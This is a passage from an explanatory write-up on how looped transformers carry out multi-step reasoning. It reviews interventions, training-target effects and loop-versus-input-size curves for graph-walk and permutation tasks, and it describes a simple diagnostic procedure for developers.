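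They then froze a model and trained a small linear map to adjust the hidden states just before one extra loop. One version of the map made the loop advance one node, with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two, with 98.2%. The map handles each token separately, so it can't look up links in the graph, which means the frozen layers had to do that.

Much of the difference between one-hop and two-hop runs was in attention. When Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's attention pattern from a two-hop run into a one-hop run, the share of two-hop answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They had chosen three models that already showed both step sizes, so the experiment shows how such models switch between the two but not how common these models are.

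A similar swap worked in Ouro-2.6B, which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on stories about a letter passing from person to person. On eight-step questions, the fine-tuned model got none of 256 right within its four loops. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from a run with a trained map raised the number of correct answers to 248.

Training targets affected which steps a loop could take. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a target after every loop or just at the end. With a map for one-hop steps, the models with a target after every loop were 100% accurate, compared with 66.5% for those with only a final target. With a map for two-hop steps, accuracy was 13.2% with a target after every loop and 50.5% with only a final target. Supervising every step makes a loop easier to read, but it may also make the model worse at taking larger steps.

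### Looking for the doubling method

On the ring, the doubling method would finish an eight-hop walk in three rounds. The orderly walks that Sesodia and colleagues found don't fit this pattern. But in one of their models, the answer appeared by loop 10 even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable. Doubling could produce this result, because it can store partial results at the positions of other nodes, which they did not probe, but other methods could produce it too. Probing every node's position for the nodes two, four and eight hops ahead would test for doubling directly.

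Zhang and colleagues looked for pairing in models that compute running products of permutations. They found a step-by-step method instead. The correct part of the output grew by a constant number of positions per loop, and training set the speed:

| Loops allowed in training for n permutations of four items | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

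The models thus learned to advance just fast enough to finish. Even when training allowed only about log2 n + 3 loops for n permutations, enough for pairing, small models advanced about two positions per loop and failed on the later positions. With 32 permutations and the resulting limit of eight loops, accuracy averaged 69% over all positions. It rose to 97% with 16 loops and fell to 78% with 48.

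An intervention supported this reading. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position and let the remaining loops run. Only later positions went wrong, but this was probably because each position attended only to earlier ones. The main models had no position encodings, so they needed that restriction to distinguish the order of the permutations. The stronger evidence is that the replacement did not affect later positions the model had already solved, and that the boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the measured speed.

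A loop can learn a parallel method if its design favours one. In Yang and colleagues' graph block, each update multiplies three copies of the hidden state together, so every loop triples the distance that information travels. In their analysis, training adjusts only the strength of the graph signal. The design already fixes the method, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary looped transformer would learn it.

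Some models learn neither method. For example, the graph transformers of Ye and colleagues used a shortcut when their training data included graphs with distances beyond the models' range.

It is less clear what the looped models of Xu and Sato learned on permutations. They handled 64 permutations in six loops. A step-by-step method would have to cover more than ten positions per loop to do that, and the fastest permutation models of Zhang and colleagues covered about four. Pairing therefore seems likely. Final accuracy alone can't confirm it, but checking which running products are correct after each loop would.

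### Plotting loops against input size

A developer can do a simpler check without probes or interventions:

- Train one model and freeze its weights.
- Choose input sizes that double each time, such as 16, 32, 64 and 128.
- At each size, run the model for one loop, two loops and so on, and record the fewest loops that give, say, 95% accuracy.
- See whether doubling the input adds a constant number of loops, as log n would, or doubles the number, as n would.

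The expected counts, assuming one round of pairing per loop, are:

| Input size | Pairing | Four items per loop | One item per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
| 64 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
| 128 | 7 | 32 | 128 |

At size 16, pairing and a fast step-by-step method need the same number of loops, so a test at one size can't distinguish them. If the number of loops doesn't grow with input size, the model may be using a shortcut, and the developer should test it on inputs designed to make a shortcut fail.

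Xu and Sato's curves for arithmetic and reachability show the logarithmic pattern. But such a curve identifies the method only under two conditions.

The curve has to come from a single trained model. If a developer trains a new model for each loop count, each model can learn a different speed, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The curve then shows how many loops the design needs, which helps in choosing between looping and chain-of-thought, but it doesn't show how one model will behave on longer inputs.

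The number of dependent steps also has to grow with the input. In sparse random graphs, like those Xu and Sato used for reachability, the distance between connected vertices typically grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of vertices. The number of loops needed by a model that advances one hop per loop would therefore also grow logarithmically. For reachability, it is better to use long paths and plot the number of loops against distance. For permutations, input size is a fair measure of the number of dependent steps.

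If the curve is a straight line, we can use its slope to calculate how many loops to run. Zhang and colleagues measured how many positions the model solved per loop on inputs of training length, then divided the length of a new input by that rate. For 48 permutations, a model that stopped after the calculated number of loops was almost as accurate as with the best loop count they could find.
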